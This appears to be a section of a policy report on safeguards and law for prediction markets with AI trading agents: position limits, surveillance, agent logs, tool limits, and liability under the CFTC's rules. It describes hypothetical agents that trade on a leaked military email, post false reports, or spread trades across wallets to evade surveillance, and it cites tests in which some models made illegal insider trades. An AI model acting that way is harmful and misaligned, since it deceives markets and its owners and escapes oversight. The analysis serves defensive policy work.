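A position limit caps how much one trader can hold in a contract. The cap should apply to shares and not just to dollars, because a small stake can win a large amount on an unlikely event. Someone who spends $2,500 on Yes shares at 5 cents gets 50,000 shares and makes $47,500 if the event happens. With a cap of 5,000 shares, they could make at most $4,750. This reduces the reward for trading on secret information or causing the event.

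Limits also restrict the traders who correct false prices. If a manipulator buys 100,000 shares through 20 wallets while an honest analyst with one account can sell only 5,000, the limit protects the manipulator. In Deck, Lin and Porter's laboratory experiment, well-funded manipulators made prices unreliable. This suggests that limiting manipulators' money would help, but only if the venue can tell which accounts share an owner.

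Agents make it easier to run many accounts. Even if every account has a different honest owner, a thousand agents using the same model could all buy the same side without any of them exceeding the position limit. A venue worried about shared mistakes would also need to monitor the agents' combined position.

### Surveillance and referrals

Both companies look for suspicious trades and report some of them to the authorities. Kalshi says it opened more than 150 investigations in the first quarter of 2026, made more than 20 referrals to law enforcement and disciplined five customers. ABC News reported that Kalshi claimed more than 200 investigations for the same quarter, so the number of investigations is uncertain.

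Shana Bautista, a former FBI official who leads a team of 16 at Polymarket, told NPR that the team receives hundreds of alerts a day. If it received 300, each member would have about 19 to review. Tupikova points out that Polymarket referred dozens of accounts with signs of military insider trading to the Justice Department before the Anti-Corruption Data Collective published its analysis of 152 suspicious wallets, so the company was not simply responding to bad publicity. Neither company can say how many insiders it missed.

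Surveillance catches some people, even over small bets. Ezekiel Enriquez, a congressional candidate in Texas, bought less than $100 in contracts on his own race. Kalshi suspended him for five years and imposed a $784 penalty, according to Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm. But a candidate's name is easy to connect to a contract on their own race.

Traders who buy gradually are harder to find. Cornerstone Research's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that in economic models, a lone insider buys slowly to avoid alerting others, while several people with the same secret race to buy and cause a visible jump. Individual trades are also harder to spot in a busy market. The Maduro case fits this reasoning. Gillison reports that the 152 wallets found by the Collective's screen for large, sudden bets did not include Gannon Van Dyke's alleged account, because the account had built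 up its position more slowly.

An agent could easily spread purchases over several days and accounts. Bautista's team looks for signs such as new wallets opened in short bursts from the same devices, but an agent could open its wallets further apart and from different devices. Honest agents could also cause false alarms. If thousands of them run the same model and read the same report, they may all buy within minutes and look like a coordinated group.

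Surveillance also depends on a company's willingness to act on what it finds. Tupikova's *Polymarket Dropped a Laundering Control as Fraudsters Ran $10m Through It* (2026), which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reports that a payment processor was rejecting more than 80% of Polymarket's US deposits as fraudulent in February. Polymarket's compliance chief wrote up the problem and later resigned.

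### Public records

Kalshi's CEO, Tarek Mansour, argues that transparent trading helps expose insiders (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). Polymarket makes the same argument about its public ledger. The Collective could find the 152 wallets it identified only because that ledger shows each wallet's history.

Imitators use the same history. Gillison reports that suspicious bets before the February 2026 strikes on Iran seemed to attract a flurry of long-shot bets from bots and large traders who had not made such bets before. An agent could copy suspicious bets on thousands of contracts at once.

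A venue could publish the price and size of each trade immediately but wait a day or more to reveal the account. Imitators would then find it harder to tell a new account's bet from a regular customer's. The venue's own investigators would still see everything immediately, and outside researchers would eventually get the full record. Polymarket would find the delay difficult to implement because its blockchain records addresses as trades settle. An unusually large purchase would still be visible on any venue.

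### Registering and labelling agents

On paper, someone is already responsible for each agent on a regulated venue. Kalshi's Developer Agreement covers programs that connect to the exchange and makes members responsible for all activity under their login. It also bans fake orders and wash trades. Kalshi's rulebook defines an "Authorized Trader" as a natural person. Robinhood, a broker, tells customers in its *Agentic Trading overview* that they are responsible for their agents' trades, including any that the agents place without confirmation.

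These rules establish who is responsible for a trade, but they don't require anyone to inform the exchange that an agent is trading. The version of Kalshi's Developer Agreement in use in February 2025 doesn't mention AI agents or require members to label automated orders. When an order comes through a login for programs, the exchange can tell that software placed it, but not whether that software is an AI agent or a simple bot. Exchanges could require owners to register the accounts their agents control and to label each order an agent places.

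A manipulator would leave off the label, and an agent that clicks through a website could pass for a person. Labels would therefore be more useful for measurement than for catching criminals. They could show how much trading comes from honest owners' agents, whether those agents all buy at the same time, and whether they supply or use up liquidity.

Owners could also privately tell the venue which model each agent runs. If most agents in a war market ran the same model, the venue would know that their agreement was weak evidence. It would be safer for the venue to publish only totals, because if it published each account's model, manipulators would know which model to test their false reports on.

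### Keeping logs

A useful log records what an agent read, which tools it used and what orders it placed, with the time of each. Such a log is more reliable than the agent's own explanation of its trades. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, recommends records detailed enough for investigators to use after a trade, along with monitoring that is independent of the agent.

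A log would show if the freight company's agent bought shares ten minutes after opening the army's email, and could clear the owner if the agent had never opened it. Kalshi's agreement already allows it to inspect records of a member's automated trading, but an inspection is of little use if the member kept no log or edited it. A broker or AI developer could keep a copy that the owner can't change, although that copy might contain the company's private correspondence.

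### Limiting tools and money

Zhang and colleagues limited what agents could do in Prediction Arena, the live trading test. No agent could put more than 15% of its account into one market, which at the start meant $1,500, or 7,500 Yes shares at $0.20. The agents could not borrow or move money between accounts. They could use only approved tools for trading, searching the web and keeping notes, and people monitored the test.

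The tool limits would have prevented several of the harms in the freight company example. An agent with no email access can't trade on a message from the army, and one with no way to post online can't spread a false report about troops. But an agent with both limits could still read a false report in a web search and save it in its notes.

The 15% limit did not prevent Grok 4.20's sudden 9% loss, which came from several related bets failing together. In a war market, an agent could get around the limit by buying seven contracts on the same military strike with different deadlines. A better rule would cap the total an agent can bet on one underlying event. The test gave the agents no particular incentive to cheat, so it can't show whether the limits would have contained an agent that tried.

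Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, tested stronger limits in a simulated stock market. They based their agents' behavior on how three recent language models traded when shown news. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every run, because each agent sold its whole position. The trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks never started in 300 runs. An automatic freeze on orders and hard limits on losses both prevented the crash, and neither had to wait for the language model to respond.

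Few builders seem to include such controls. Wang and Saxena examined the released code for seven academic trading agents and found no position limit or automatic stop outside the model. The omission is partly understandable because none of the releases could place orders, but people may copy the designs into agents that do trade.

Their result may not fully apply to event contracts. When a strike happens, the price of Yes should jump from $0.20 to nearly $1, and freezing the whole market would delay that move. Freezing only the agents that suddenly spend far more than usual would do less damage.

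Brokers have already adopted some limits. Robinhood's agents trade from a separate account, and Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* says customers must approve each trade unless they change the default. Finder says customers can disconnect an agent with one tap, and agents can't yet trade event contracts. The broker Public does offer event contracts, through Kalshi. Its AI turns a customer's request into fixed rules, which the customer must approve (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*). The program then can't trade outside those rules, so it is closer to a bot than to an AI agent. It can't decide to lie, but a manipulator could still trigger a rule such as "buy if the odds rise by 10 points."

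### What AI developers can add

A few AI companies could influence the agents of many amateur traders. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Robinhood's customers can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models for agents in its app. Robinhood (2026) says more than 150,000 customers opened accounts for agents between May and late September.

Developers can train models to refuse to spread false reports or trade on confidential tips. In Henselmans and Prinzhorn's repeat of the insider trading test, some models never made the illegal trade while others often did, which suggests that developers' choices matter. Developers can also ban market abuse in their usage policies and suspend customers who break the rules, but a ban has little effect unless they can detect violations. Developers and brokers would often need to share information to recognize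 a scheme, because a developer may see an agent's instructions but not its trades, and a broker sees only the trades.

Models could also usefully ask the user by default before placing any order on a sensitive event. *Kalshi MCP*, a connector that lets chat assistants trade on Kalshi, leaves confirmation to the settings of the user's AI program. Developers would also need to stop their staff from trading on what customers' agents were about to buy, which would be valuable secret information. None of these measures covers someone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer.

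### Quoting odds responsibly

News organizations can make manipulation less rewarding by reporting how easily a price can be moved. The economist Rajiv Sethi told NPR that election odds can become self-fulfilling if people believe a candidate is losing momentum. A newspaper that quotes a 20% chance could add, for example, that a $5,000 order would probably move the price by five points and that one account made half of the day's purchases. For markets on Kalshi, only the company can supply one account's share of purchases.

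Publishers could also quote a one-day average. If someone pushes a price from 20 to 30 cents for 45 minutes, the average rises by only about 0.3 cents. This would have reduced the effect of the short attacks on the 2004 presidential market, but not of Rasooly and Rozzi's pushes, which lasted for weeks. An average also reacts slowly to real news, so a publisher should show the latest price beside it. For a possible strike, the publisher should also show the prices for several deadlines.

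### When traders go elsewhere

The main objection to all these safeguards is that traders can move to a venue that doesn't use them. Kalshi says it refuses markets on military decisions and outcomes, but CBS News' *Suspected insider accounts net $2.4 million on Polymarket Iran war bets* (2026) reports that people bet more than $1 billion on them on Polymarket between January and mid-May 2026. This shows that one venue's refusal leaves most of the problem in place, though not that Kalshi's refusal drove anyone to Polymarket.

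Agents could make it easier for traders to switch platforms. An agent with a cryptocurrency wallet could search several platforms for the same contract and trade wherever the checks were weakest. Rules on labels, logs and tools would then apply mostly to honest owners. The rules would still be worthwhile, because an honest owner's agent can misuse a secret or act on a false report without the owner intending any harm.

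Moving to a smaller venue reduces a trader's potential profit. In the earlier example, where a would-be attacker could raise the chance of an attack from 5% to 50%, the expected profit was about $20,000. With a tenth as many shares on offer, it would be about $2,000. A refusal by Polymarket would therefore achieve much more than Kalshi's, at least until another venue attracted as much money. A smaller venue is cheaper to manipulate, but its prices matter less if newspapers don't quote them and brokers don't connect customers to it.

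In the table, "tested" means the safeguard has worked in at least some cases in a real market or an experiment. "Plausible" means it has a good argument behind it but little direct evidence, and "weak" means it does little to reduce the harm or is easy to avoid. The ratings apply only to venues that adopt the safeguard.

| Safeguard | Price manipulation | Outcome or settlement manipulation | Insider trading | Markets on violence |
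|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing contracts | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible |
| Identity and employment checks | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Weak |
| Position limits, with identity checks | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Weak |
| Averaged settlement prices | Weak | Tested, on Bitcoin contracts | Weak | Weak |
| Surveillance and referrals | Plausible | Plausible | Tested, on people | Weak |
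| Public trading records | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible, but helps imitators | Weak |
| Agent registration, labels and model disclosure | Plausible | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Agent logs | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Weak |
| Limits on an agent's tools and money | Tested, in simulated stock trading | Plausible | Plausible | Weak |
| Refusals by AI models | Plausible | Plausible | Tested, in simulations | Weak |
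| Fuller information beside quoted odds | Plausible | Weak | Weak | Weak |

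## What does the law forbid, and can it reach AI agents?

A trader can avoid a platform's rules by switching platforms, but the law is harder to avoid. US regulators can remove contracts on war from American exchanges, and prosecutors can charge traders who lie or who bet on secrets they had a duty to keep. However, the fraud rules depend on what somebody knew or intended, which is hard to establish when an AI agent chose the trade. Only people have been prosecuted so far, so the conclusions about agents are inferences from the wording of the law and from cases about simpler programs.

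### Event contracts as derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat. The main US law on derivatives, the Commodity Exchange Act, gives the CFTC authority over several kinds, including swaps. Since 2010 the definition of a swap has covered payments that depend on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence," according to the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). A strike on Iran clearly qualifies because it could move oil prices, but it is less clear whether a celebrity's engagement does.

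The public may trade swaps only on an exchange registered with the CFTC. A registered exchange must list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation," enforce its contract terms and watch for suspicious trading. Until 2000 it needed the agency's approval for each new contract, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026). Now an exchange can certify that a contract complies with the law and open trading on the next business day. Exchanges listed about 162,000 event contracts a day in April 2026, according to the law firm Katten, so the agency could not have examined each one beforehand.

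Exchanges' duty to avoid listing contracts that are easy to manipulate would rule out many sensitive events if the CFTC enforced it strictly. The CFTC considers whether a small group can control the outcome and whether settlement depends on subjective or disputed facts, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don’t Predict (and Those Who Do)* (2026). For example, a politician can control the outcome of a contract on which words they will use, and a contract on whether air defenses intercepted a missile is likely to depend on disputed facts. The CFTC can suspend a listing while it pursues the exchange for a false certification, or it can bring an enforcement case.

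### The special rule on war and killing

In 2010, Congress gave the CFTC a more specific power, which lawyers call the special rule. The agency may ban event contracts that involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming if it finds them contrary to the public interest. A 2011 regulation appears to ban all such contracts outright, but the agency's current leaders say they must judge them case by case.

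Much of the argument about the special rule has been about elections. In 2023 the CFTC blocked Kalshi's contracts on which party would control Congress. It reasoned that betting on an election was gaming and warned that the contracts could reward people for spreading misinformation. A federal judge overturned the decision in 2024, ruling that the special rule concerns the event behind a contract and that an election is not a game. The agency dropped its appeal in 2025, after a change of leadership.

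In February 2026 the CFTC withdrew a strict proposal from 2024, and on June 10 it issued a more permissive one.

| Type of contract | 2024 proposal | June 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| War, terrorism, assassination | Banned as a category | Judged case by case, but "highly likely" to fail |
| Elections | Count as gaming, so banned | Do not count as gaming |
| Results of professional and college sports | Banned | Count as gaming, but unlikely to fail |

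The CFTC approved a final version of the 2026 proposal on December 4, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). The press release did not describe the rule's provisions, so it doesn't show whether the agency changed its approach to war. Under the proposal, the rule would take effect 60 days after official publication. If the final rule keeps that delay, it will take effect in February 2027 at the earliest.

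Under the proposal, whether a contract involves war or assassination depends on the event that decides the payout. A contract on whether Russia will hit Kyiv with missiles or drones involves war, but one on whether oil will close above $120 a barrel does not, even if a war is the most likely cause. A contract on whether Nicolás Maduro will leave office involves assassination if his killing would count as a Yes. The exchange could avoid this by listing the ways of leaving that count, such as resignation, election defeat or natural death.

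It is unclear whether the test would have allowed Kalshi's contract on Ali Khamenei, because his killing ended the contract without making Yes win. The test would probably have allowed Polymarket's contract on criminal charges in the Cornell case. The CFTC says a contract on a fraudster's conviction concerns a court's lawful decision, not the fraud, and the same reasoning should apply to a decision to bring charges.

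The test also permits close substitutes for a bet on war. Cleary Gottlieb explains that the agency treats a contract on how much oil passes through the Strait of Hormuz as a contract on shipping. An officer who knew an attack on Iran was coming could profit from that contract too.

When a contract does involve war, the agency would, under the proposal, count dangers against it including leaks of military secrets, disputed facts, misleading prices and rewards for violence. But it would count in the contract's favor if a ban would push trading to less regulated foreign markets. Exchanges could make that argument for almost any popular war contract, since Polymarket's international platform already offers so many.

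The procedure is also slow. The CFTC must begin a review within 10 days of the listing and then has 90 days to decide. It can ask the exchange to suspend trading during the review but cannot force it to. If an exchange listed a contract on February 1 about whether a strike would happen by February 28, the agency could take until May 12 to ban it, long after the exchange had paid the winners. A ban would still discourage similar contracts later, but as of late June 2026 the agency's current leaders had not begun any reviews under the special rule, according to the Congressional Research Service.

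### A soldier, an employee and a good analyst

Unlike the special rule, which covers contracts, Rule 180.1, the CFTC's main rule against fraud, covers traders' conduct. It forbids intentional or reckless deception and misleading statements in connection with a swap. Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct*, point out that the rule creates no general duty for traders to reveal what they know. Trading on confidential information breaks the rule only if the trader obtained or used it deceptively, in breach of a duty to its source.

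A soldier who promises to keep a raid secret and then bets on it has plainly breached a duty to the government. Another part of the Commodity Exchange Act makes such cases simpler by barring federal employees from using non-public information from their jobs to trade swaps for personal gain. Lawyers call this the "Eddie Murphy rule," after the star of *Trading Places*, a film in which two brokers try to profit from an advance copy of a government crop report.

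An employee who bets on a company's unpublished figures usually breaches a duty to the employer. If the employer has given permission, there is no deception and probably no violation of Rule 180.1, although the exchange's own rules might still forbid the trade.

An analyst who works out the date of a raid from public flight records and satellite pictures has no duty to keep it confidential, so the rule allows the analyst to trade. The same should be true of an AI agent that works out the date from the same evidence. But it is hard to prove which evidence the agent used, as the earlier example of the freight company showed.

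Some lawyers doubt that the rule suits prediction markets. De Silva (2026) notes in *CFTC Trading Rule Can't Police Prediction Markets Yet* that the CFTC modeled it on a rule for securities. There is a good case for the view in that title, because a company director who trades the company's shares owes a duty to its shareholders, while people who bet on a raid generally owe one another nothing. Applying the rule therefore requires finding a broken promise to whoever owned the secret.

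That approach works poorly when the trader controls the event. A politician who bets on his own speech has not taken anyone's secret, because the decision was his. George Santos also posted misleading statements about his plans, and those posts provided the element of deception. A trader who told no lies might have been harder to punish. Levin and colleagues treat influence over an event as a separate risk from misuse of information, and note that some venues forbid more than the government may be able to prosecute. A legal ban on betting on events one controls would cover such trades without punishing research.

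### How regulators look for offenders

The CFTC's enforcement division warned in February 2026 that its powers cover insider trading, wash trades and manipulation on prediction markets, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. The agency has a small staff and has turned to AI for help. Its chairman, Michael Selig, said in May that its tools analyze trading patterns and flag possible manipulation, as reported in Ars Technica's *The US is betting on AI to catch insider trading* (2026). Staff use the results to decide where to investigate and when to subpoena a trader.

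This is a sensible way to use imperfect tools, because a flag leads to questions and not directly to a penalty. But like researchers' screens for suspicious wallets, the tools may flag many innocent traders.

The CFTC announced a new reporting rule for event contracts on November 23, according to Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts* (2026). Exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities, and the new reporting system begins on January 29, 2027, according to Tupikova's *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026). This data could help investigators connect several accounts to one owner, but a name will not show whether the owner or an AI agent chose a particular trade.

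The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, is also watching for fraud and insider trading, especially in contracts on company earnings, according to *SEC eyes enforcement action over prediction market insider trading* (Stephanie, 2026). Some event contracts may be security-based swaps, which the SEC regulates. In June the two agencies asked for public comment on how to decide which contracts qualify. The answer could determine which agency brings the case against an auditor who bets on a client's earnings.

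### States and foreign venues

Many US states regard sports contracts as gambling and want to regulate them. The CFTC says federal law gives it sole authority over registered exchanges, and by June 2026 it had sued authorities in eight states. Courts disagree with one another. A federal appeals court ruled in Kalshi's favor in 2026 and described the agency's authority over event contracts as exclusive. According to Paul Weiss, a federal judge in Nevada had earlier ruled that another exchange's event contracts were not swaps.

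*CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that in October the CFTC proposed to include event contracts in the definition of a swap but exempt licensed sportsbooks. Without the exemption, the argument that a contract on a football game is a swap could have applied to ordinary sports bets too. The proposal also covers contracts on politics and culture, according to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*, so the dispute matters for sensitive events. If the CFTC wins, a state could not ban a contract on a raid once the agency had allowed it.

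Trading on offshore venues is harder to police. Selig has promised to find and pursue Americans who hide their location to use Polymarket's international platform. Foreigners trading on a foreign venue are harder to reach, because the Act's swap rules apply abroad only to activity with a direct and significant connection to US commerce, or to attempts to evade the law. Lawyers at the firm Akin think the case against Google employee Michele Spagnuolo may clarify how far US law reaches, according to Law360's *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach*. A later round of CFTC rules may deal with blockchain-based markets, according to KPMG (2026).

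AI agents could add to the confusion over which country's law applies. An agent might run on a rented server in one country, for an owner in another, and trade on a venue that claims to be in neither. The owner's location would probably matter most, but investigators would first have to find the owner.

Britain generally regulates bets on public events as gambling, so the definition of a swap matters much less there. The Gambling Act 2005 makes cheating a crime, and cheating can include deception or interference with the event people bet on. In April 2025 the Gambling Commission charged 15 people over bets on the date of the 2024 general election. The British offense fits rigging an event better than Rule 180.1 does. It is less clear whether using inside information alone counts as cheating.

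### Bills in Congress

After the raid on Venezuela, Representative Ritchie Torres introduced the Public Integrity in Financial Prediction Markets Act of 2026. According to Paul Weiss, the bill would bar certain government employees from trading event contracts if they have access to important non-public information. Access is easier to prove than use, because a prosecutor could show that an officer attended a briefing without proving that it prompted the bet.

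Other bills, including the Death Bets Act, target the contracts themselves. If Congress banned contracts about war or death, the CFTC could no longer approve them and would not need to conduct the 90-day review. The ban would do little about offshore venues unless the government could also enforce it there.

These bills are still pending after the November 2026 elections, but any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. Members of the new Congress would then have to reintroduce them.

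### Whose state of mind counts?

Suppose the freight company's agent posts the false report about Norland's troops and sells its shares at a profit. If the owner had written the report, this would be a straightforward case of fraud. But Rule 180.1 applies to a person who acts intentionally or recklessly. An AI agent is not legally a person, so prosecutors would need to find a person who acted that way.

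Intent is easier to prove when the owner ordered the false report. In 2015 a US jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia of using computer programs to place large orders that he intended to cancel. The programmer testified that Coscia wanted the orders to work as a decoy. Coscia's instructions showed his intent even though software placed the orders, and an owner's messages to an AI agent could show the owner's intent too.

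An owner who asked only for as much profit as possible is harder to prosecute. Recklessness requires, roughly, a danger so obvious that the owner was almost certainly aware of it. An owner who had seen the agent post false reports before would probably count as reckless. Published tests could also make the danger more obvious over time. Some models broke rules far more often than others in simulated jobs, so giving one of the worse ones an account with no controls is riskier. But a court might reasonably doubt that an amateur trader had read the tests.

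Prosecutors could also use a provision of the Commodity Exchange Act that treats what an agent does for someone, within the scope of the job, as that person's own act. "Agent" here has its older legal meaning, someone who acts on another's behalf. If the provision covered software, the owner could be responsible for the false report without knowing about it. But the Act refers to an "official, agent, or other person," which suggests that the agent must be a person. Even if a court treated the report as the owner's act, it would still have to decide whether anyone had meant to deceive.

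Singapore's highest court considered a related problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault at the exchange. To decide whether the seller had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court asked what the programmer had known and believed. That makes sense for a bot that only follows its programmed rules. But the developer of a language model has never heard of the freight company's bet on Norland, so asking what the developer knew would usually not help a court.

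Developers are difficult to convict even when they build a tool for one customer. US prosecutors tried Jitesh Thakkar in 2019 because his company had written software for a trader who admitted to placing deceptive orders. The judge dismissed one charge, the jury could not agree on the others, and the prosecutors dropped the case. A company that sells a general-purpose model knows much less about each customer's plans. Prosecutors would have a stronger case against such a company if it advertised an agent for manipulation or ignored warnings about a particular customer.

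Brokers registered with the CFTC have a clearer duty to supervise how their staff and agents handle customers' accounts. This duty applies more clearly to an AI agent the broker supplies than to one a customer connects from outside. A broker's terms may say that customers are responsible for their agents' trades, as Robinhood's do, but a private agreement can't cancel the broker's duties to the regulator.

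### Strict liability, supervision or registration

Lawmakers could hold owners responsible without proof of intent. They could impose strict liability, which would make an owner liable for whatever the agent did, or a duty to supervise, which would make the owner liable for failing to take reasonable precautions. The table shows how each approach would apply to the freight company.

| What happened | Current fraud rule | Strict liability | Duty to supervise |
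|---|---|---|---|
| Owner told the agent to post a false report | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Owner knew of earlier false reports and did nothing | Probably liable | Liable | Liable |
| Owner never checked, and the agent bet after reading the army's secret email | Doubtful | Liable | Probably liable |
| Owner blocked the email and set limits, but the agent got around them | Probably not liable | Liable | Probably not liable |

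Strict liability is simple and gives owners a reason to choose a well-behaved model, but its effect depends on the penalty. Suppose a false report earns $1,000 and the authorities catch one case in four. If the owner only has to return the profit, dishonest agents still earn their owners $750 per report on average. The owner would have to pay $4,000 when caught to bring the average gain down to zero, which is harsh for someone who took every sensible precaution.

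A duty to supervise would work better than the current rule, which gives owners a reason not to monitor their agents. If an owner never reads an agent's logs, it is harder to prove that the owner knew what the agent did. A duty to supervise would make that neglect an offense in itself. Regulators could ask whether the owner had limited the agent's tools, kept a log and responded to warnings, which are all easier to prove than intent. The main difficulty is deciding how much supervision is reasonable to expect from an amateur with $2,000. A sensible compromise would make every owner return profits from an agent's misconduct and reserve further penalties for those who had failed to supervise it.

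Registration would help investigators find an AI agent's owner, though it would not settle who is to blame. The CFTC proposed in 2015 to register some automated traders in the futures markets, and abandoned the plan in 2020. The European Union requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to notify their regulators and keep controls on their systems. Both schemes were designed for professional firms. Registering every amateur with an AI agent would be far more burdensome. It would be more practical to make brokers and exchanges keep the list, and to require registration only above a certain trading volume. An owner who planned to break the law could still trade offshore through an anonymous wallet.
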